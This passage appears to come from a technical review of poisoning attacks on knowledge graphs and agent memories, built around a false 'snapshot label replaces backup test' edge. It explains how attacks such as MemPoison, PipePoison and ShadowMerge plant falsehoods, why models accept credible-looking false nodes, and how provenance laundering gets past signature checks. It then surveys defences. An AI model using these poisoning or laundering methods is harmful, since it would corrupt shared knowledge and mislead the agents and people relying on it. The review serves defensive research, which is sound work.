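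The detectors that Wen and colleagues tried found at most 12% of the altered passages. The detectors included a perplexity filter, a language model asked to spot contamination and, for UKPA, a check of whether the edited passage still meant roughly the same as the original. A team that keeps old versions of its sources can list every changed word with an ordinary file comparison. The team would still have to decide which changes are legitimate, but a person could read every change to a runbook that is edited a few times a month.

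### Triples inserted directly

Some knowledge graphs, such as Wikidata, let members of the public add facts, so an attacker can write a triple directly without getting it past an extraction model. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the country where the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot. One added edge between Manchester and England completes a path from the film to the United Kingdom, and the system answers "the United Kingdom".

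In one set of experiments, the attacker can read the graph and add triples but can't change or delete anything. The attacker doesn't know the correct answers and never sees the system's output. Every added triple uses entities and relations already in the graph, which makes it harder to spot. A language model suggests five plausible wrong answers to each question, and a second model, trained on the graph, predicts the chain of relations that a system would follow to find the answer. The attacker then adds any missing edges needed for that chain to lead to a wrong answer.

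Zhao and colleagues used WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general-purpose knowledge graph. Each question comes with its own section of Freebase, averaging about 4,200 triples, and the attacker could add at most 20 more, or about 0.5%. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| System | WebQSP, clean | WebQSP, attacked | CWQ, clean | CWQ, attacked |
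|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 36.5 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 41.8 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 46.9 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 46.3 | not run | not run |

Adding the same number of random triples barely hurt the systems, with RoG's score on WebQSP falling only to 67.4. The damage therefore comes from completing a path that the system is likely to follow. F, which shares a node with T, works the same way.

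The attacked systems often kept the right answers and added wrong ones. On WebQSP, RoG still found 64% of the right answers, down from 76%, but only 34% of the answers it gave were right, down from 74%. A planner that reads both T and F is in a similar position because it still has the correct rule.

In tests of RoG and SubgraphRAG, the selector picked up at least one planted triple for more than 90% of questions, so any resistance came mostly from the model writing the answer. Of the systems that scored well on unpoisoned graphs, GCR held up best. It uses a model trained on the graph to propose answers and a general-purpose model to choose among them. The attacker's answer came first in 14% of GCR's WebQSP answers, compared with 43% of RoG's. A stronger model alone was not enough. With RoG's search results held fixed, F1 scores fell by 39% for GPT-4 and 44% for Llama 2, a much weaker model,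 though both models are now old.

Zhao and colleagues tested no defences, and their attacker has less power than the one in Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' study of a production code graph.

### Notes that agents take themselves

If agents write to the shared memory, an attacker can plant a falsehood through ordinary conversation with one of them. In MINJA, an attack on agent memories, the attacker's messages contain invented reasoning steps that lead to a wrong conclusion, and the agent saves them as a record of past work. When another user asks a similar question, the agent finds the record and may follow the same reasoning. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* that this works only if the victim's agent reads the same memory. A team's shared graph would meet that condition.

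In many newer memory systems, a model picks out what seems worth keeping from a conversation and rewrites it, which can destroy an attack. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection this gives. It tested personal, medical and financial assistants with three such systems (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0) and gave each assistant 2,000 genuine entries. All three looked up entries by similarity of meaning rather than by following edges in a graph.

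MINJA succeeded in 6% to 45% of tests against a store that saved everything, and in 1% to 26% against the selective memories. AgentPoison, which ties its false examples to a trigger phrase, succeeded in 43% to 72% of tests against the store that saved everything, but in at most 31% against the selective memories, and in 2% or less against LangMem and Mem0. The selective memories often discarded the trigger as irrelevant, reworded it, or saved it separately from the false claim.

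Wang and colleagues designed an attack, MemPoison, to survive this treatment. Its trigger looks like a name, because models usually copy names unchanged when they summarise. The attacker also links the trigger and the false claim in one statement, so that the memory system is likely to save them together. With one poisoned entry added to 2,000 genuine ones (about 0.05%), the attack succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests. Accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed within four points of normal.

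In tests of two defences, a strict perplexity filter on new entries cut the attack's success rate to 40%, but it also removed genuine entries, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71%. Having a language model reword both the entries and the queries left the attack's success rate between 77% and 89%.

The model that decides what to save may matter more. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from a memory that another component had written, MemPoison succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant, Claude also chose what to remember, and only 20% of attempts got into memory and 12% succeeded. The success rate there was 71% with GPT-5.4 and 96% with GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues credit Claude's safety training, which seems to have helped more when the model was deciding what to store than when it was using retrieved memories. The comparison is only suggestive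 because the two tests differed in other ways, but it favours having a careful model decide what to store.

An attacker who can't talk to the agent can leave a web page for it to read. Zang and colleagues give the example of a documentation page that falsely names the attacker's server as a program's official download site. The agent saves this as an installation note and recommends the server in a later session.

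A change that helps planted text at one stage of this process can hurt it at another. In four earlier attacks on four memory systems, Zang and colleagues found that changes that made the planted text easier to retrieve lowered the share that got into memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. Their own attack, PipePoison, adjusts the text by running the whole process on the attacker's local copies of agent systems. Across the eight defences they tested, 41% to 66% of attempts still influenced what the agent did or said.

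### What access each attack needs

Security researchers usually describe attackers by their access to the model. Shahriar and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who can only send queries and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the system prompt, and a white-box attacker has the model's weights or gradients. They add that someone attacking an agent may have other powers, such as writing to memory or publishing content that the agent will retrieve. For a shared graph, these powers matter more than access to the model. Liang and colleagues call GragPoison a black-box attack, and Zhao and colleagues use the same term for their attack in *RAG Safety*, but GragPoison's attacker only publishes text, while the attacker in *RAG Safety* reads and edits the graph itself.

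| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| GragPoison | Add text and know the target questions | Graphs built from text |
| KEPo | Add text and query the system | Graphs built from text |
| TKPA | Edit trusted text and work out the graph's structure | Graphs built from single documents |
| UKPA | Edit trusted text | Graphs built from single documents |
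| Zhao and colleagues | Read the graph and add triples | Sections of an existing graph, Freebase |
| MINJA | Talk to an agent that shares the victim's memory | Agent memories searched by similarity |
| MemPoison | Talk to the agent or leave content for it to read | Agent memories searched by similarity |
| PipePoison | Publish a page that the agent reads | Agent memories |

The graph experiments all measured answers to questions, and none used a graph of procedures, so nobody has yet measured how often an edge like F would survive extraction from a web page and enter such a graph. The memory experiments are closer to how an agent team works, but turning a saved note into a triple adds a step that could remove a trigger or separate it from the false claim. F has no trigger, so it avoids that risk. Blocking direct edits would protect the operations team from an attacker like the one in *RAG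 Safety*, but it would not stop F from arriving in the reading agent's notes.

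## How a false edge becomes a wrong action

F, the false edge according to which a snapshot label replaces the backup test, causes harm only if a selector picks it, the planner treats it as true and builds a plan on it, and the executor carries out the plan. Bommireddy and Bommireddy divide the route from evidence to action into five stages. First, a falsehood enters the graph, or an edge stays there after someone has corrected its source. Second, the selector retrieves it. Third, the model draws a conclusion from it. Fourth, the agent uses the conclusion to search again, save a note, message another agent or call a tool. Fifth, people rely on the result. The stages can repeat, which gives an early falsehood extra influence, because the first edge an agent retrieves shapes its next query and therefore the evidence available to any later check.

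This chain is a synthesis of earlier research and has no experiments of its own, but it helps in reading other people's. If each stage depends on the one before it, the chance that F leads to an untested restore is a product:

Pr(untested restore) = Pr(stored) × Pr(selected | stored) × Pr(believed | selected) × Pr(carried out | believed)

If each factor were 80%, the product would be about 41%. Most experiments fix one or two of the factors at 100% and measure the rest, so their success rates tend to be higher than the rate for the whole chain.

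### Three added nodes and a false verdict

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues measured belief, the third factor. They designed six scenarios around their production code graph of 42 million nodes. In five of the scenarios, they added a total of 19 nodes to the live graph and removed them afterwards.

| False data | Nodes added | Conclusion the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| A fake new version of a software package, and a fake successor to it | 3 | The attacker's package is the latest |
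| A chain of packages that ends in a malicious one | 3 | The malicious package is a normal dependency |
| A function that cleans user input but does not exist in the code | 3 | The program is safe from SQL injection |
| A fake monitoring account | 4 | The company is collecting its security events |
| Insecure code presented as established practice | 6 | Developers should copy it |
| Changed properties on an existing function | 0 | Developers have fixed an SQL-injection flaw |

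The third scenario received the most testing. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a field where a program expects ordinary data, and programs guard against this with a function that cleans the input. The attacker added three linked nodes to the graph, representing a function that receives a request, then a cleaning function that didn't exist, then a function that queries the database. These nodes made up 0.000007% of the graph. Before the attack, the agent correctly answered that it could not confirm that the input was cleaned. After the attack, it followed the links and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

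Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues then gave nine models a tool for querying the graph and asked each one, 30 times, whether the program was protected. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added caveats to six of its answers, and a stricter scoring that doesn't count those six as acceptances lowers its rate to 80%. The models also accepted the fake package in all 270 trials. Newer models have since replaced all nine, and the results do not show how the newer ones would behave.

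In the main test, the tool returned the same three false nodes for every query, so the model always received them. Repeating the test on a live poisoned database gave matching rates, but the question again named the function under attack. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model treats a false record as true once it has retrieved it, not how often it would retrieve one.

Acceptance depended heavily on the wording of the question. The 269 acceptances came from a yes-or-no question. When the researchers instead asked for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models mostly hedged rather than recognizing that the data was false. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues regard the direct question as more typical for an agent. The operations team's planner could receive either kind of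 question. "Does this backup still need a test?" is direct, while "Draw up a plan to restore the service" is open but still requires the planner to commit to a list of steps.

The attacker's skill mattered as well, up to a point. The researchers compared four levels of care on three of the models:

| Quality of the false data | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| Suspicious names | 0% |
| Reasonable names, but a visible flaw such as the wrong file type | 15% to 32% |
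| Correct naming conventions and a reference to a known security standard | 100% |
| The same, with invented reviews and test reports in support | 100% |

The 100% at the third level again counts Claude's answers with caveats as acceptances. An attacker who can read the graph can learn its naming conventions, so the third level is not hard to reach.

GPT-5.1's response also depended on how the data reached it. It rejected the false claim every time the researchers pasted the data into the prompt as text, but accepted it every time a tool returned the same data. A team that tests its planner by pasting false edges into a chat window could therefore miss that the planner accepts them from a tool.

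### Why sound reasoning does not help

The models in these trials reasoned well from false premises. A cleaning function between the user and the database would lower the risk if it existed. A better reasoner with the same false premise reaches the same conclusion, and thoroughness can make things worse. In the scenario with a chain of packages, the malicious package is two links away from the program, so only an agent that searches carefully will find it and report it as a normal dependency. In the cleaning-function scenario, the agent found no trace of the function in the team's task records but kept its conclusion, reasoning that such records don't cover every code change.

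To reject a falsehood, an agent needs something that contradicts it. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studied this with agents that look for security flaws and consult a store of 8,651 write-ups by other people. The store holds text, not a graph, but the study's measure is closer to action than a verdict would be, because a false write-up counted as adopted only if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found nowhere else. The paper sorts claims by two kinds of evidence, the files in front of the agent (*S*) and what the model already knows (*K*).

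- Level 1: *S* is enough to confirm or refute the claim.
- Level 2: *S* is not enough, but *K* is.
- Level 3: neither is enough, usually because the claim concerns how some outside software behaves when it runs.

Agents almost never adopted false claims at level 1 and almost always adopted them at level 3. At level 2 the result depended on the model. In a test with false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the three about well-documented vulnerabilities and adopted all seven level-3 claims about flaws that became public after its training data ended. An earlier generation of the model had adopted the remaining claim, about the database Redis, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject it. Although better models can't supply missing evidence, they can thus move a claim from level 3 to level 2.

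Park and colleagues assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly by looking at which claims the model adopted, so the levels describe the outcomes more than they predict them. In some runs they also withheld correct write-ups to see what happens when the model has only the false one. The general idea still fits the one scenario in which the models in Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' study mostly resisted the poisoning. They accepted the insecure code in only 0% to 20% of trials, because they recognised a disabled certificate check as bad practice whatever the graph recommended. They could judge the content but not where it came from, so they would have no similar basis for rejecting a plausible falsehood about local practice.

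F could fall on either side of this line. Most models probably know that a label is no substitute for a test, which would put the bare claim at level 2. But if the claim is that this team's storage system attaches the label only after a successful trial restore, it concerns how a particular system behaves. The surest way for the planner to check it is to test the backup, which is the step F removes. T does not settle the question either, because F reads as an exception to T.

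True records do help when they independently support the right answer. *MemDoctor* (2026) distorted records in an agent's memory of illustrated conversations. When nothing else in memory supported the right answer, the distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points over undistorted controls. When other records or saved images supported it, the increase was 10 points. The study injected errors rather than staging attacks, and its agent ran on a fairly small model. The backup test rests on T alone, so it resembles the case with no other support.

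### What a false entry does to a procedure

In a graph of facts, the planner has to work out what a false record means for its plan. In a graph of procedures, the edges already describe what to do next. Lu and colleagues define theirs as

*G* = (*V*, *R*, *E*, Φ), with *E* ⊆ *V* × *R* × *V*

where *V* contains the steps, *R* the kinds of transition and *E* the edges from one step to the next. Φ attaches each edge's three texts, including the condition under which it applies. While an agent works, the system matches its last action to a node and collects the transitions that lead onward from there, up to two steps ahead. A language model turns this neighbourhood into advice, and the agent chooses its next action with the advice in view. If no node matches, the model receives the whole graph. The agent is free to ignore the advice.

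In such a graph, T would be a path from "restore requested" to "test backup" to "restore service". F would add a second path, from "restore requested" to "read label" to "restore service". Both are two steps long, so an agent at the start would get advice based on both, and the second involves less work. An attacker with write access might not need to add a path. Suppose the edge from "test backup" to "restore service" has the condition "when the test has passed". If the attacker changes that to "when the test has started", the team could restore from a broken backup even though all the nodes and edges are still in the right place.

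A false entry can damage a procedure in at least five ways:

| Kind of failure | Change in the graph | In the restore procedure |
|---|---|---|
| An added step | A new node on the path | The plan deletes old snapshots first |
| A removed precondition | A deleted edge, or a shortcut around it | The plan leaves out the backup test |
| A reversed order | An edge that points the other way | The plan restores first and tests afterwards |
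| A swapped tool | Another tool, source or setting in the same place | The plan uses a test script from an outside address |
| A check falsely marked as done | A changed property | The backup counts as tested, though nobody tested it |

F removes a precondition by offering a substitute for it. The kinds differ in how easily a person could catch them. Someone who reads the plan can spot an added step or an unfamiliar address, but has to know the procedure already to notice a missing step. A check falsely marked as complete is even harder to catch, because the plan would be correct if someone had tested the backup.

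Some results from Lu and colleagues show how much a bad graph can hurt an agent's performance, although they did not study attacks. On 56 conversation tasks, an agent succeeded 87.5% of the time without a graph, but only 58.9% of the time with a graph that an expert had designed by hand and that turned out not to suit the tasks. Revising the graph after failed runs later repaired it. In one revised version, a single edge led straight from analysing the question to finishing. The agent took this shortcut, skipped the step of working out what the user had asked for, and answered the wrong question. After the next revision deleted the edge, the agent took the missing step and succeeded. That revision also changed the advice on another edge, so the shortcut may not have been the only cause of the failure.

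These graphs are small. Six of the seven in Lu and colleagues' main experiments had 7 to 17 nodes and 7 to 27 edges. A false edge in a graph that size competes with very few true ones, whereas a false fact about code is one among millions. But a person can read 27 edges in a few minutes.

An agent can also miss a precondition when no entry in the graph is false. Lu and colleagues point out that a selector that picks edges one at a time by their similarity to the query may return the advice for submitting an answer without the edge for checking the answer first.

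### From one agent to the next

The planner hands the executor a plan that contains neither T nor F. Bommireddy and Bommireddy describe three effects that make such errors hard to trace. One bad edge can influence many plans and agents, which they call amplification. An error in the graph can look like someone else's mistake by the time it surfaces, which they call relabelling. Summaries and handoffs can also drop the information an investigator would need. All three could happen to the operations team. Every restore plan might leave out the test, the engineers might blame the planner, and the log would show only that the executor followed its instructions.

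Ordinary errors already spread this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs to their original errors and found a median of five recorded hops between the error and the first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and the belief then led to an action. In 90% of the failed runs from one multi-agent system, Magentic-One, the run contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. The planner that reads both T and F and follows F would be a similar case, although none of these failures involved an attacker.

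A handoff carries an error to one agent once. A shared store offers it to every agent that looks up the subject, for as long as the entry remains. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowMerge*, tested this on Mem0, here set up to store what agents learn as a graph. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends one message and can't see the graph. The system extracts a false relation from the message and merges it into the shared memory, where it affects a different user's request. Luo and colleagues factor the part that the attacker can influence most in the same way as the chain above:

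Pr(extracted and merged) × Pr(retrieved | extracted and merged)

The false relation has the same starting node and type as a true one but leads to a different value. For the operations team, it would look like (restore service, requires, snapshot label) next to T. Mem0 keeps both relations and leaves the model to choose between them.

Luo and colleagues ran 113 such experiments with GPT-5.5, followed by 565 requests from other users about medical research, shopping and the use of workplace tools. The attack produced the attacker's intended output 93.8% of the time on average, 50.3 percentage points more than the best earlier method, with little effect on unrelated requests. This is strong evidence that one writer's edge can steer another person's agent. However, each memory held only 20 unrelated interactions and one true one on the subject before the false one was added, so a team with years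 of records might see a lower rate.

The idea that one corrupted agent can mislead a group is older than shared graph memories. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform where outside developers contribute agents. The attacker alters one agent's weights in two steps, first training it to argue with persuasive evidence and then changing a fact it believes. The agent joins a group chat with normal instructions and spreads the false fact without any sign that it is lying. In the experiments, the other agents increasingly accepted the fact as the conversation went on. Some agents saved the chat and looked it up later, so the false fact outlasted the conversation. The models were Vicuna, Llama 3 and Gemma, all small by today's standards, and the saved chats were plain text. The attacker also had to control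 an agent, which planting F does not require.

Later work has found the same weakness in stronger models. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), GPT-5 answered 17.6% of factual questions wrongly on its own and 41.6% under the influence of other agents with assigned roles. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) measures how far a group has adopted a false statement in each round as a number *S*(*t*), and defines false consensus as *S*(*t*) staying above a threshold τ for a set number of rounds. This excludes brief confusion that the group corrects by itself. The paper also notes that agents can adopt a statement by rewording it or by relying on it without mentioning it. A search of the operations team's messages for the word "label" would therefore miss a plan that has no test in it.

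### Written back as experience

The agents may record how each restore went. F does damage only when the backup is broken, and most backups probably work. Each time the team skips the test and the restore succeeds, an agent can truthfully note that checking the label was enough. Soon the graph holds several entries from trusted agents supporting F, and the outside page is no longer the only source for it.

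Dash and colleagues describe two attacks that exploit this habit of learning from experience. In the first, which resembles MINJA, the attacker plants an invented record of a successful task, and the agent later repeats its steps, which might include downloading a configuration file from the attacker's address. The second works on agents that turn completed tasks into reusable skills. If the attacker gets an extra step into one task, the agent saves it as part of the skill because nothing marks it as foreign, and repeated use reinforces it.

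Agents can also learn bad procedures without an attacker. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, notes that a lesson from a single failed run can become a permanent rule that nobody has tested. A skill that worked once can be wrong after the environment changes. An investigator who finds F should therefore not assume that someone planted it.

Once an error is in memory, correcting the conversation is not enough. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separated two ways an error can pass from one turn of a conversation to the next: through the updated memory and through the follow-up question. The memory usually contributed more, and repairing it helped more than repairing the question. Repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining error. For the operations team, that would mean correcting any plan still in progress as well as deleting F and the notes based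 on it. Bommireddy and Bommireddy propose measuring this by recovery completeness, the share of affected graph entries, memories, logs, outputs and human records that a team can find and correct.

### Evidence of wrong actions

Most of these experiments measured what agents said. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues scored written verdicts, and no agent in their trials changed any code. There is direct evidence that poisoning leads to wrong actions, but most of it comes from studies of text memories rather than knowledge graphs.

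The closest match to F is *MemoryGraft* (2025), in which the attacker used ordinary documentation to plant false records of successful work in an agent's memory. The agent then took unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or reusing out-of-date results. A few planted records made up a large share of what it retrieved for related tasks. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that misleading records of past workflows led agents to repeat the unsafe steps in those records, such as sharing passwords, while completing their tasks. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) traced one complete case across two sessions. An agent stored a destructive command because it looked like a maintenance rule, then later retrieved it and deleted its own working files. This case shows that the whole chain can occur, but not how often. Park and colleagues also observed some agents dismissing a real flaw and others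 pursuing one that did not exist.

There is less evidence for graphs. About three in ten of Luo and colleagues' requests involved tools, and those requests came from a benchmark that simulates high-risk tool use. Lu and colleagues recorded real changes in which steps an agent took, but the changes resulted from badly designed graphs, not attacks. None of these studies planted a false edge in a graph of procedures and counted the steps that agents then skipped, added or reordered. The reversed order has the least evidence of the five kinds because none of the studies isolated it.

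A team could run this experiment on a copy of its own graph. It would add one false edge of each kind, give the agents routine tasks with simulated tools, and record whether each edge was selected, whether it changed the plan, and whether the executor followed that plan. It would also need runs on the unaltered graph, because agents sometimes skip steps even without an attack.

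## Recording where each node and edge came from

T and F are triples of the same form, so a planner can't tell from them that T came from the team's runbook and F from a stranger's web page. The graph has to store each entry's provenance separately, which means recording who wrote it, when, from what source and through which intermediate steps.

### What a record holds

Existing systems differ in how much they record. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives every item an origin, a fixed creation time and a pointer to the evidence behind it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) also lists every later change, with its time and the agent that made it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds the entry's parents, which are the stored entries the model had in its context when it wrote the new one. A graph built from text should also record the extraction step, because an engineer may need to go back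 and read the original sentence. The sentence behind T's "requires", for example, contained the word "normally".

For the operations team, the records might look like this:

| Field | T | F |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The runbook, which the operations engineers maintain | The reading agent |
| Source | Restore procedure, version 12 | A page on an outside website |
| Time | 3 March | 9 June |
| Extraction step | From a sentence in the runbook | From the reading agent's note |
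| Parent entries | The runbook passage | The note, whose own parent is the page |
| Later changes | None | None |

If only nodes had records, F would go undetected. Its node "test backup" came from the runbook, so checking that node would show a trusted origin but not where the edge came from. Properties need records too, because an attacker can change them on a genuine node, as in one of the attacks on the production code graph. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose attaching a signed record to each graph entity that links its current state to the event that created or last changed it. An agent would then see any unexplained change marked as unverified. They did not build or test this, and they note that current MCP implementations do not pass provenance to agents.

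An entry's parents are the things that influenced it, but they are not necessarily evidence for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, stresses this difference and notes that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. A long list of parents therefore doesn't make F more credible.

Updating a memory system can erase the record of where its facts came from. In Zhu and Wu's comparison of memory systems, Mem0 overwrites a fact when it changes and loses the old version's history, and Memobase deletes the original messages after processing them. Zep, which is built on Graphiti, marks an outdated edge as invalid and keeps its link to the conversation it came from.

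### Binding an origin to an entry

Provenance is useless if an attacker can write it. If the extraction model fills in the source field, an attacker could label the outside page as an extract from the runbook, and the model might copy that label into the field. The simplest protection is for the platform to fill in the field according to the channel through which the content arrived. The system in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this and ignores any statement in the content about its origin.

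Platform metadata doesn't protect against someone who can edit the database. To make such edits detectable, the system can compute a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes. The writer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Ouyang and Hou sign every field, including the list of parents, and add each entry to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place. If an attacker altered the condition on a procedural edge, the signature would no longer match.

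A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key wrote exactly this content, but not that the content is true. Patil (2026) measured how much this limitation matters in *RAGShield*, which treats poisoning as a software supply-chain problem because a false document enters a knowledge base much as malicious code enters a program that others then install. Software suppliers attach signed statements of origin to their products, and RAGShield likewise requires each document to arrive with a hash, a source, a trust level, a time and a signature. Because signatures can't stop a dishonest insider, RAGShield also compares new documents with the existing collection and flags those that appear to contradict it, lack support or lie far from the rest of the topic.

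Patil tested this with 500 text passages and 200 questions. The table shows the attack success rate in each case.

| Attacker | No defence | Signature and hidden-text checks | Content comparison only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

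Content comparison alone did as well against insiders as the full system, so this test gives no evidence that signature checks lower the attack success rate any further. Signature checks do have the advantage of working no matter how convincing the false text is. The test used a simpler stand-in for real signatures, and none of the material was a graph.

When an insider changed one number in each of 20 existing documents, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the full system, because the content comparison covered only new documents. Patil suggests storing each document's hash at the start and requiring fresh approval for any change. The approval would have to come from a second person, since an insider with a key can also sign the altered version.

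Patil also derives a limit on what an outsider can achieve when a share *p* of the documents has valid signatures:

success rate ≤ (1 − *p*) × success rate without the defence

This formula assumes that attacks weaken in proportion to the unsigned share. BadRAG needed only ten planted passages, so a small unsigned part of the collection might be enough for an attacker, and the formula probably overstates the protection.

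Each agent also needs its own key, because a signature identifies the key rather than the writer. If the team's three agents share one database login and one key, as the tools in the production code graph shared one session, the record can't show which of them wrote F.

Signing takes little time or storage. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements, writing a signed entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one took less than 0.1, far less than a call to a language model. Patil estimates 384 bytes of storage per document. At that rate, a graph with 42 million nodes would need about 16 gigabytes for its nodes, and more for its edges. Getting sources to sign is harder. Most government documents and web pages are unsigned. Refusing all unsigned material would keep out F, but also nearly everything else the reading agent finds, so a team that wants outside knowledge has to admit some unsigned material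 but trust it less, for example by giving it a low starting confidence.

### How an untrusted origin disappears

Even with honest writers and valid signatures, F can end up looking like the team's own knowledge. This is provenance laundering, and it takes only ordinary steps:

1. The reading agent opens the outside page, and the platform labels the text as external.
2. The agent summarises the page in its own words: labelled snapshots do not need a backup test.
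3. The agent saves the summary as a note. The writer field names the reading agent, and the signature is valid.
4. The extraction model turns the note into F and records the note as its source.
5. Weeks later, the planner finds F under the name of a trusted colleague.

Xu and colleagues tested how often memories lose their origin when a model condenses what an agent has seen without instructions to track sources. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, at least 95.8% of the memories from external content read like the user's own history or an established workflow. This doesn't always cause immediate harm. With one small model, 99.0% of the memories had lost their origin, but only 8.3% of the attacks succeeded, so counting only harmful actions would have missed most of the problem. The models that wrote the memories were mostly small open ones, though memories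 derived from a 70-billion-parameter model's work were just as vulnerable.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two other routes. A trusted tool can return an attacker's content, as when the team's internal search engine displays the outside page. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places so the copies look like independent agreement.

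Signatures don't help with any of this. Ouyang and Hou tested a laundered entry against a defence that checked only signatures, and it got through because the agent really had written it. Their system, which also traced the entry's parents, blocked it. These tests followed a fixed script without a live model, so they show whether each mechanism catches the case, but not how often an attack would work in practice.

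### Passing on the least trusted origin

The remedy is to give a derived entry no more authority than its least trusted source. Xu and colleagues rank origins from unknown through external, trusted tool, user history and user-confirmed up to system. For a claim *q* in a memory *m*, their rule is

authority(*q*, *m*) ≤ min { authority(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }

where each *o* is something the agent observed. F goes back to an external page, so F ranks as external however often agents rewrite it. The rule applies to each claim separately. A summary that combines T and F can keep the runbook's authority for "a restore requires a tested backup", while "labels replace the test" stays external.

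The rule works only if the system knows what each entry came from. Ouyang and Hou can have a second model estimate how strongly each parent *p* influenced a new entry *c*, as a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1. They number trust levels from 0 for trusted to 3 for external and pass on the worst level among parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

level(*c*) = max over *p* of level(*p*), counting only parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

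An attacker can exploit the rule that an entry counts as trusted if no parent's weight passes the threshold τ. In one test, the weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with each rewriting, so the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With τ at 0.3, that link loses its external label. The label also disappears if an attacker mixes in enough trusted material to push the bad parent's weight down to 0.2, or if the agent never records the parent.

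A team can avoid the estimates by giving every entry in the model's context full weight. The external label then persists however many times an entry is rewritten, but harmless notes also get labeled external if an outside page was open. Refusing sensitive actions based on entries without recorded parents closes another gap, but in Ouyang and Hou's analysis, that setting also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly.

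Louck argues that derivation links are the wrong basis for trust because an attacker can break them. In tests on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1, laundering succeeded 47% of the time against a defence based on such links and 68% with no defence. Louck's alternative, TMA-NM, fixes each entry's authority when it is written, according to its origin, and gives the lowest level to anything made from untrusted input. TMA-NM also has to know which inputs went into an entry, but it records them automatically whenever content passes into a tool or a note, instead of asking a model which ones mattered.

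### Limiting what an entry may authorise

Labels have an effect only if the system enforces them. In Xu and colleagues' system, a program outside the language model checks each tool call before it runs. Reading requires only external authority, and navigating to a page requires user history. Sending, deleting, buying or changing a password requires a confirmation the platform recorded for that target. The reading agent could still use the outside page to answer questions, but not to authorise a deletion.

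Both the records and the check are necessary. In one set of 30 attacks and 12 legitimate tasks, every attack succeeded without a defence, and every attack still succeeded when each memory's text mentioned its source. Running the check without reliable records stopped all the attacks but also blocked all the legitimate tasks. With both in place, no attack succeeded and every legitimate task went through.

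The attack success rate was zero largely because the check required a recorded confirmation, which the attacks lacked. The results with faulty records are more informative. With 20% of the provenance missing, still no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate tasks went through. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they labelled 10% of risky actions as less risky, 11.2% succeeded.

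Louck's check lets agents use outside knowledge when it has enough support. If an untrusted entry was the source of the value that matters in an action, such as the recipient of a payment, either two independent trusted sources must confirm the value or the user must approve that exact action. TMA-NM stopped every direct and laundered attack in the main tests and allowed every legitimate action that had such support. It also worked on top of Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded from half to zero.

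Louck also used a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach. In a small model with three memory entries and up to two sessions, it found no state, out of 3,270, in which untrusted content caused an action without the required support. It found violations when the check relied on content or derivation links, and when an entry's origin was not recorded when it was written. The checker also confirmed that no single step can break the safety rule, and an argument by hand extends this result to memories of any size.

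The guarantee depends on correct origin labels and independent sources. In Louck's tests, the defence held when the attacker controlled one trusted source. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, but requiring a third source stopped them. The success rate was also 67% when the two compromised sources shared an owner or supplier, unless the system recognised the connection and counted them as one. For the operations team, a wiki page copied from the runbook should not count as a second source.

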